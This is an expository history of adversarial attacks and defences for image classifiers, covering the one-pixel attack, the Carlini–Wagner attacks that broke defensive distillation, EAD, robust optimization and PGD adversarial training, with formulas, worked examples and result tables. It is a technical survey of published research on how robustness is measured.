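When an attack can change only one pixel, the search is small enough to run without gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with about 16.8 million possible colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them.

Each candidate consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. In every generation, it makes 400 new ones, each by combining randomly chosen existing candidates. A new candidate replaces its parent if it raises the probability of the target class more, or lowers that of the correct class more. The attack runs for up to 100 generations and needs only the network's output probabilities.

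Su and colleagues gave two reasons for such a tight limit. First, by changing very few pixels, they could explore thin slices of the space around an image, whereas most attacks explore a ball. Second, they hoped the limit would hide the attack. No earlier method could guarantee an imperceptible change, and they saw modifying as little as possible as the most direct remedy.

They first tested the attack on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and noisy images. The table gives the share of images for which changing one pixel was enough to produce a wrong label.

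| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random changes | Original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The figures for the original CIFAR-10 are the better measure because they cover only images that the network had classified correctly, whereas the Kaggle figures include images that it had already misclassified. Random one-pixel changes also succeeded on nearly half of the Kaggle images for one network, so the classification of many of those images must have been easy to change. On ImageNet, the attack changed AlexNet's classification of about 16% of 150 images.

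The higher numbers nevertheless became well known. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes a success rate of 70.97%, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. Su and colleagues wrote in a table caption that one pixel is enough for most natural images, although the table lists success rates of 35.20% and 31.40%. The same table lists success rates above 90% for FGSM, which changes all 1,024 pixels, on the same two types of network.

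Su and colleagues also argued that their results weaken Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation, in which many small changes add up to a large one. The two attacks are hard to compare on this point because the one-pixel attack makes a large change to its single pixel. In the Kaggle experiments, the pixel's colour values moved by 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on average, far more than the 16 levels that Kurakin and colleagues had allowed. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

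The number of pixels an attack changes is only loosely related to how visible the changes are. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a follow-up to the one-pixel attack, allowed changes to five pixels but also made the search favour small changes. The average change fell to 19.39 levels per colour channel, and the altered images looked as good as those from the one-pixel attack or better, although their L0 distance was five times as large.

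## 2016 to 2017: The Carlini–Wagner attacks for all three norms

The saliency-map attack was also used to test defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues introduced in late 2015. They adapted it from distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. In the defensive version, both networks are the same size, and the aim is to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input.

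The method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for class i, the probability of that class is

exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

where m is the number of classes and T is a constant called the temperature. An ordinary network uses T = 1. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. If the logit for one digit is 10 higher than the logit for another, the first digit is about 22,000 times as probable as the second at T = 1, but only 1.1 times as probable at T = 100.

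The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and uses it to label the training images with probabilities instead of single classes. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature and resets the temperature to 1 for deployment. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the reset, but they called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

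Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used the saliency-map attack to try to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 features. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it.

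These results concerned L0, since the attack limited the number of features changed. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added a test using FGSM on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel did not name a norm, but Carlini and Wagner interpreted the result as a claim of security under L-infinity.

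### Why the earlier attacks failed

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) showed that the attacks had failed for a superficial reason. During training, the distilled network divides its logits by T, so it learns logits about T times as large. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

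Once T is back at 1, these large logits push the probability of the top class to almost exactly 1. A gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of 500, which gives the less likely class a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit number can't hold a value that small, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. An attack that uses this gradient then has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is close by.

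Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the saliency-map attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM effective against distilled networks, and they later wrote that they could not explain why.

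This first break covered only L0. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) revised the defence, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes the revision as a response to numerical instabilities in the original.

### Three distances already in use

In "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks", Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks under L0, L2 and L-infinity. They said they chose these distances because most existing work had used one of the three, and because Papernot and his colleagues had defended distillation under two of them.

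Neither reason concerns human perception. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and that "we pass no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal". They left the search for a better metric to future work. Elsewhere, they say they rely on earlier work suggesting that Lp norms approximate perceptual distance reasonably well.

Matching the existing distances made sense for their case study, because an attacker only has to break a defence under the limits its authors chose to refute their claim of robustness. A new defence may need testing under other limits too. But Carlini and Wagner also hoped that other researchers would use their attacks as a benchmark for future defences, and anyone who did so would adopt the same three distances.

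### Distance plus a penalty for the wrong label

All three attacks start from a targeted minimum-norm problem, with t as the target class. As in the L-BFGS attack, a penalty f replaces the condition on the label. Carlini and Wagner required f to be zero or less exactly when the network outputs t, and solved

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c × f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Szegedy and colleagues had used the network's training loss as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and chose one based on logits:

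f(x′) = max(M(x′), −κ)

M(x′) is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. If the logits are 9 for "3", 6 for "8" and 2 for "5", and the attacker's target is "8", then M is 9 − 6 = 3. It reaches zero when "8" ties with "3", and becomes negative once the network classifies the image as "8". With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's usual setting, f stops falling at the tie, and after that only a smaller perturbation can reduce the total. A larger κ requires a more confident error.

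Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidate objective functions on 1,000 random instances and reported the MNIST results. With randomly chosen target classes, the attack always succeeded with either the logit margin or the training loss, but the training loss produced perturbations about 25% larger. They called the training loss the worst of the seven, even though three others, all computed from probabilities, succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

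Carlini and Wagner traced the differences between loss functions to the constant c, which has to balance the distance against the loss f throughout the search. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large near the end. Losses based on logits work better because logits change almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example.

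### Choosing c and keeping the pixels valid

A linear example shows what c does. Let the distance be the squared L2 norm, let M be 0.4 at the original image, and suppose that a perturbation δ lowers it by g·δ, where g = (3, −4, 0, 1). We ignore the limits on pixel values. Before the label changes, the attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c(0.4 − g·δ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = cg/2, which lowers the margin by 13c, so c must be at least 0.4/13, or about 0.031. At that value, δ has a length of 0.078, which is the L2 distance to the boundary. With half that c, δ is half as long and the label stays the same.

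A larger c does not change the exact solution, because f never goes below zero. Gradient descent may still do worse with a large c, because its first steps depend almost entirely on f and it can settle on an unnecessarily large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of cases the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. In their comparison of loss functions, they searched for c with 20 rounds of binary search and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, in each round, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target.

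To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they replaced the perturbation with a new variable w:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so the optimizer can change w freely and still produce a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.982, and a w of −2 gives 0.018. In the comparison with random targets, clipping the pixels after each step gave perturbations about 2% shorter than tanh did, so the tanh method was not essential to the attack.

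An image file also needs whole-number brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner rounded the result to the nearest level and, if rounding made the attack fail, adjusted pixels one at a time until it worked again. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored this step, which matters little for large perturbations but more for changes of one or two levels.

### One attack for each norm

**L2.** The squared L2 distance is smooth, so the attack can apply gradient descent to the whole formula. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Carlini and Wagner repeated it from several random points around the original image, each no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

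The **L0** attack minimizes the number of changed pixels. That count has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so the attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. It first finds an adversarial example with every pixel free to change. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel. It resets the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, fixes it there, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer change the label.

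Suppose one pixel changed by 0.30 and lowers f at a rate of 0.5, while another changed by 0.05 and lowers f at a rate of 8. Multiplying each change by its rate gives contributions of 0.15 and 0.40, so the attack freezes the first pixel even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack had to change 1.5 times as many pixels. The saliency-map attack adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them. Both attacks may change more pixels than necessary.

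**L-infinity.** Carlini and Wagner first tried putting the L-infinity norm directly into the formula they were minimizing. This worked very poorly because the norm penalizes only the largest change to any pixel. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm penalizes only the first change, so the next step might reduce it to 0.49 while the second grows to 0.51. The norm then penalizes only the second change, and the search can keep alternating between the two without making progress.

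They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimize c × f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixels of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The printed formula omits the absolute value around δᵢ. This must be a slip, because without it a pixel could darken with no penalty. With τ = 0.4, the attack penalizes both pixels in the example at once, by 0.10 and 0.09. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and repeats, so reaching a limit of 0.16 takes about 17 reductions.

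### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. The table gives the average distance for randomly chosen target classes. If an attack sometimes failed, the average covers only its successes, and its success rate follows in brackets.

| Norm and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
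|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, saliency map (better of two versions) | 45 | 58 | could not run |
| L2, Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity, Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity, iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity, FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

DeepFool does not aim at a particular class, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own L2 attack on the easiest target class. DeepFool's average L2 distances were 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, while theirs were 1.36 and 0.17.

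The improvement was therefore large for L0 and L2, and small for L-infinity, where iterative FGSM already worked well. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM needed a smaller average L-infinity distance (0.0078) than Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.0092), although they say that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. Their attack was also about ten times slower.

Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by one grey level, or about 0.004, which matches their average L-infinity distance when any wrong label would do. The average was 0.006, or one and a half levels, for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class. The result still matters for the precision argument for L-infinity, because a change of one level was often enough to cause an error.

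### Results on distilled networks

Against networks distilled at T = 100, all three attacks succeeded on every image. The table again gives average distances for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% success rate is not directly comparable with the 0.45% that Papernot and colleagues reported, because they stopped each attack at 112 features, while Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. For L0, this difference does not explain the gap. The attack changed an average of 19 pixels on MNIST, and only 36 even for the hardest of the nine target digits, well below the limit of 112.

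Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That fits the MNIST results, where the distances rose by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80% but remained very small.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. The average distance found by the L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

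Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and raised κ so that this network misclassified them with high confidence. With κ = 40, all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. A κ of about 20 was enough for examples to transfer from one ordinary network to another.

Carlini and Wagner therefore advised researchers to test new defences with both high-confidence examples and a strong direct attack. They also advised establishing robustness under L2, because they expected a defence that stopped their L2 attack to stop the other two. This is plausible for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack at every stage. It is less so for the L-infinity attack, which doesn't run the L2 attack, and an L2 ball doesn't cover the same images as an L-infinity ball.

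### From case study to convention

Within a year, other researchers were using the three norms to organize their experiments. Xu, Evans and Qi tested a defence against eleven attacks in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), grouping the attacks under L-infinity, L2 and L0. They wrote that the distance is meant to model how close an altered image must be to the original to fool a human observer. They used these three norms because popular attacks did.

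Their defence simplifies an image and compares the network's answers before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. The defence can simplify an MNIST digit by rounding every pixel to black or white, or by median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The table shows Carlini–Wagner attacks that tried to make the network read each digit as the next one up. The network misclassified all of these images before simplification, and the last two columns show how many it got right afterwards.

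| Attack | L-infinity | L2 | Pixels changed | Correct after rounding | Correct after 3 × 3 smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.251 | 4.091 | 49.1% | 100% | 43% |
| L2 | 0.656 | 2.866 | 44.0% | 83% | 51% |
| L0 | 0.996 | 4.538 | 4.7% | 0% | 67% |

Each attack has the smallest distance in its own norm. Rounding removes the L-infinity changes because a black pixel raised to 0.25 becomes black again, but it preserves the L0 changes because they turn pixels almost fully black or white. Smoothing does better against L0 because it removes isolated specks. Testing either method under only one norm would have been misleading, so the three norms were useful here even without a theory of perception behind them. Xu and colleagues ran these tests with attackers who did not know about the defence.

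Ready-made code made the grouping easy to follow. Xu and colleagues took FGSM, its iterative version and the saliency-map attack from CleverHans, whose first version had offered only FGSM. They used the original implementations of DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks. Carlini and Wagner had also taken the saliency-map attack from CleverHans, and they published the code for their own attacks. A researcher could test all three norms with existing code but would have had to write a new attack for any other distance.

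Surveys repeated the same three norms. *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018) recommends further work on defensive distillation under various distance metrics, such as L0, L2 and L-infinity.

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022), Carlini recalls that several earlier papers had never defined what they meant by "close", or had used a strange distance. He thinks that an attack covering all the usual distances helped establish them as "the common ones used". By his count, the original paper had become the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference. Many readers could therefore have taken their norms from it, though the citation count doesn't show how many did.

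Carlini considers the exclusive focus on norms a fault of the paper. He writes that he and Wagner should have made it clear that other metrics matter and encouraged work on better ones, which the field still hadn't done very well five years later. He adds that in many security settings an attacker may make very large changes or create an entirely new input. He defends the use of small perturbations because they are harder to attack with, and an attacker who can succeed within a tight limit can also succeed without one. This is a good reason to use them when attacking a defence, but a defence that withstands small changes may still fail against large ones.

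### The missing L1 norm

Lowd and Meek had used L1 for spam, and Biggio and colleagues had used it for PDF malware, but Carlini and Wagner left it out without arguing against it. Carlini had not read the field's early work, but he and Wagner did cite the Android malware study by Grosse and colleagues, which also used L1. Carlini and Wagner probably omitted L1 because they were matching the distance metrics in existing attacks on image classifiers, and no well-known attack on image classifiers used it.

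Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, set out to fill this gap with an elastic-net attack, named after a statistical method that combines L1 and L2 penalties. They kept Carlini and Wagner's logit-based f and added an L1 term:

minimize c × f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The elastic-net attack by Chen and colleagues is the same as the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack when β, the weight on its L1 penalty, is 0. A positive β favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged. Chen and colleagues argued for L1 because it measures the total change and is a convex substitute for L0, which makes it possible to search for sparse perturbations without choosing pixels one by one.

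The tanh method did not work well for this formula, because the results hardly changed with β. Chen and colleagues suggested that the cause was the L1 term, which has a sharp corner at zero. They instead took an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms and then shrank the perturbation. Any coordinate within β of its original value returns to that value, and every other coordinate moves β closer to its original value. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.004, −0.03 and 0.2 become 0, −0.02 and 0.19. The method then clips the pixels to the valid range.

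Chen and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeded about as often as the best L2 and L-infinity attacks on both ordinary and distilled networks, and more often than those attacks when adversarial examples made for one network were used against another. On MNIST, nearly 99% of the examples made for an undefended network fooled a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner had also fooled distilled networks with transferred examples without an L1 term, but Chen and colleagues found that adding one improved the success rate.

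Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training on L1 and L2 examples together made networks more resistant. They proposed L1 as a complement to L2 and L-infinity.

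## 2015 to 2017: Robust optimization and the L-infinity ball

Carlini and Wagner measured the smallest change to an image that made a trained network misclassify it. Other researchers set a limit in advance on how much an attacker could change an image, then trained networks to perform as well as possible against the worst attack within that limit. They took this approach from robust optimization, the branch of mathematics concerned with finding decisions that still work when some of the data are wrong.

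A slight change in the data can turn the best solution to a problem into a poor one, or into no solution at all. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, explain how robust optimization deals with this. One defines the set of possible errors in the data, called the uncertainty set, and then chooses the solution with the lowest loss under the worst error in that set.

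Suppose one choice of weights gives a classifier a loss of 0.1 on an image and up to 2.0 on permitted variations of it. Another choice gives 0.3 on the image and at most 0.5 on the variations. Ordinary training would select the first because its loss on the original image is lower, but robust optimization would select the second because its worst-case loss is lower. The set of permitted variations, called the uncertainty set, needs some limit because no classifier does well if an attacker can replace the whole image, but that limit doesn't have to be a bound on a norm.

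### From Wald to neural networks

The idea is much older than deep learning. In the 1930s and 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. In 2009, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor connected robust optimization to support vector machines. In Shaham and colleagues' summary, training with a penalty on the size of the weights can give the same classifier as training on worst-case data without the penalty. The duality rule for linear scores suggests why, because an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖₂, which is small when the weights are small. Globerson and Roweis had also trained against a worst case in 2006, but their uncertainty set consisted of inputs with features deleted.

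In 2015, two groups applied robust optimization to neural networks: Huang, Xu, Schuurmans and Szepesvári, in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and Shaham and colleagues. Both found the worst-case loss too hard to compute, so they replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which an attacker can maximize in one step.

Shaham and colleagues tried this with L1, L2 and L-infinity balls. The L-infinity step is FGSM, so they could describe Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's adversarial training as a variant of their method. The L1 step changes a single pixel, which was enough to cause an error on some MNIST digits. They trained one network with each norm, then tested each network on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network with all three kinds of step. The table gives each network's accuracy.

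| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| L1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| L2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| L-infinity | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The network trained on L-infinity steps did best in every column, though its lead over the L2 network was small and may have depended on the radius of each ball. The test was also easy, because the attacker had made the examples for a different network. When Shaham and colleagues attacked the new networks directly, they used only FGSM, which suits the L-infinity network.

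They wrote that one could choose the uncertainty set to suit the problem, and did not argue that L-infinity was the right choice. They also considered a set that follows the data. If real images lie near a curved surface within the space of possible images, the set could contain only the part of an L2 ball that lies on that surface.

### A worst case over any set of changes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the worst case the basis of both attack and defence. They traced their formula to Wald:

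minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximization is a fixed-budget attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is adversarial training. FGSM and its iterative version both approximate the inner maximum.

The formula also defines what a defence should achieve. Earlier defences often targeted particular attacks, so a new attack could defeat them. If the maximum loss over S is small for an image, no perturbation in S can cause an error, however the attacker finds it.

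S, the set of permitted changes, can be defined in any way. Mądry and colleagues wanted it to capture perceptual similarity, so that a permitted change would leave an image looking much the same. Their only justification for the L-infinity ball was that it "has recently been studied as a natural notion for adversarial perturbations", and they cited Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

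The 2014 paper offers little support for this use of the norm because its arguments concerned file precision, linearity and ink, not which norm best matches what people see.

Mądry and colleagues also gave no reason for their budgets, which were 0.3 for MNIST and 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10. Both numbers were already in use. The CleverHans report had used 0.3 in its example, and 8 was within the range that Kurakin and colleagues had considered barely visible on much larger photographs.

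### Projected gradient descent on two pixels

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity ball, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
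4. Clip every pixel so that it is within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values of 0.50 and 0.10, and let ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. The first pixel may lie between 0.20 and 0.80, and the second between 0 and 0.40, because pixel values can't be negative. The random start is (0.72, 0.05), and the gradient there is (2.0, −0.3). The attack raises the first pixel by α and lowers the second by α, which gives (0.82, −0.05). Both values are now out of range, so they are clipped to (0.80, 0).

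At this new point the gradient is different, say (−0.4, 0.9). The next step gives (0.70, 0.10), which needs no clipping.

The L-infinity ball and the valid pixel range are both boxes, so their overlap is also a box, and clipping each pixel separately gives the nearest permitted image. An L2 ball takes slightly more work, because shrinking the perturbation to fit the ball and then clipping may not give the nearest permitted image. For example, with an L2 radius of 0.3, the point (0.82, −0.05) is too far from the original, at a distance of about 0.35. Shrinking the perturbation to length 0.3 gives (0.77, −0.03), and clipping the negative pixel to zero gives (0.77, 0). The nearest permitted image is about (0.78, 0).

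These two balls differ little in the computation they require. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* that other sets can require much more, because returning a point to the set may itself mean solving an optimization problem. A researcher who replaced the ball with a better model of human perception might have to solve that problem after every step, for every training image.

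Mądry and colleagues gave a practical reason for using the sign of the gradient: it makes the step size easier to choose. In the example, the first pixel's gradient was almost seven times as large as the second's, but both pixels moved by 0.1. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move by up to 0.4 in total, enough to get from its original value to the edge of the ball. With raw gradients, the distance would depend on how steep the loss was for that image and network. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed L2 length would also solve most of this problem, so this is a better argument for fixed steps than for L-infinity.

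### Training on the worst case found

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to alter each batch of training images, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, supports this procedure. It shows that if δ is the worst perturbation for the current weights, a small step that lowers the loss at x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss.

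The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

Madry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on examples from FGSM, a single-step attack. It classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but none of the images from PGD, which takes many steps. They attributed this to label leaking, in which a network learns to recognize FGSM's perturbations. They also criticized Shaham and colleagues for testing only with FGSM and reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate.

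Network size also mattered. Very small MNIST networks could learn the task from ordinary images, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same label. A robust classifier has to separate the balls around the training images, not just the images themselves, which can require a more complicated boundary.

### A hundred thousand starting points

The loss can have many local maxima in the ball, points where every small change lowers the loss. PGD climbs to one of them, but the loss might be much higher at another. To see how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues chose several test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one.

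The runs ended at many different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image. But the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

First-order attacks use only the gradient of the loss, and Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD was close to the strongest possible one. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would also resist every other first-order attack. They compared robustness to first-order attacks with security in cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with a realistic amount of computing power.

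A hundred thousand starts are few for a cube in 784 dimensions, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. All the runs also used the same method, so if the gradient pointed the wrong way over most of the ball, every run could stop at a similar loss and miss the same error. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

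### The results and the public challenges

The next table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. PGD used 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, as in training. The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
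| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design classified only 6.4% of FGSM images correctly. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images but 3.5% under the 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training helped greatly on both datasets, but it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result significant "but still far from satisfactory".

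They published their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks in two public challenges, one for each dataset. For the MNIST challenge, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and kept the weights of one secret. Attackers could then test whether images prepared on the public network also fooled the secret one.

In August 2018, Zheng, Chen and Ren presented a stronger attack. Schott, Rauber and colleagues cite that work in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) for a revised MNIST accuracy of 88.79%. This drop of half a percentage point supports the view that PGD had come close to the worst case within the L-infinity ball. On CIFAR-10, later leaderboards list networks with much higher robust accuracy at the same budget.

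### One number for robustness

Earlier papers had reported robustness in ways that were hard to compare, such as distances in different norms and attack success rates under different limits. An average distance also depends on how a paper handles images the attack fails on.

Once researchers agree on a dataset, a norm and a budget, attackers and defenders can compete over a single percentage, each defence's robust accuracy. A new attack can only lower this figure, by finding errors that earlier attacks missed. A program can check every entry, as in the 2017 competition, so nobody has to judge whether the altered images still look right.

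Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks for L-infinity balls of 0.3 and 8 grey levels. Anyone who wanted to compare a new defence with theirs therefore had a reason to use the same norm and budgets, although a fixed L2 ball or a fixed number of changed pixels would also have given a single percentage.

The single percentage also doesn't show accuracy at other budgets. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the value used in training. Schott and colleagues compared it with their own network, which also resisted L-infinity attacks. At ε = 0.3, the network from Mądry and colleagues had 88% accuracy and theirs had 77%, but at ε = 0.35 Schott and colleagues' network was more accurate.

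### Resistance to L2 and L0 attacks

Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks against L2-bounded attacks. They reported that the MNIST network still had good accuracy at an L2 radius of 4.5, which they thought allowed changes large enough to confuse people. If this had been correct, training against one norm would also have made networks robust under another, and the choice of norm would have mattered less.

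Schott and colleagues tested the published MNIST network with a wider range of attacks. The L2 version of PGD needed a median distance of 4.8 to cause an error, which seemed to confirm the claim. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients, needed a median distance of 1.4, about the same as turning two pixels from black to white.

The first layer of the network probably explains the difference. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters compare each pixel with a threshold and output zero if the pixel is darker. Small changes to a black pixel then have no effect, which is a good defence when no pixel can change by more than 0.3. The gradient for that pixel is also zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot detect that turning the pixel white would change the answer.

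The network learned these thresholds through PGD training alone, and they fit the 2014 argument about ink and no ink. Mądry and colleagues also tried building similar filters by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD could fool the resulting networks on every test image.

The table shows the median distance to an error for five MNIST classifiers, using the best attack that Schott and colleagues found for each image.

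| Classifier | L-infinity | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Network that rounds pixels to black or white | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Analysis by synthesis, with rounding | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

Adversarial training made the network about four times as robust as an ordinary one in L-infinity but only slightly more robust in L2, and it made the network less robust in L0. An attacker had to change nine pixels of a typical digit to fool the ordinary network, but only four to fool the adversarially trained one. When the attacker could change up to 12 pixels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was zero.

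These results are consistent with the ones for L-infinity. If every pixel of a digit changes by 0.3, the L2 length of the change is 8.4, and the network usually still classifies the digit correctly. It fails on L2 changes one-sixth as long because an attacker can put the whole change into a few pixels, which the L-infinity limit doesn't allow.

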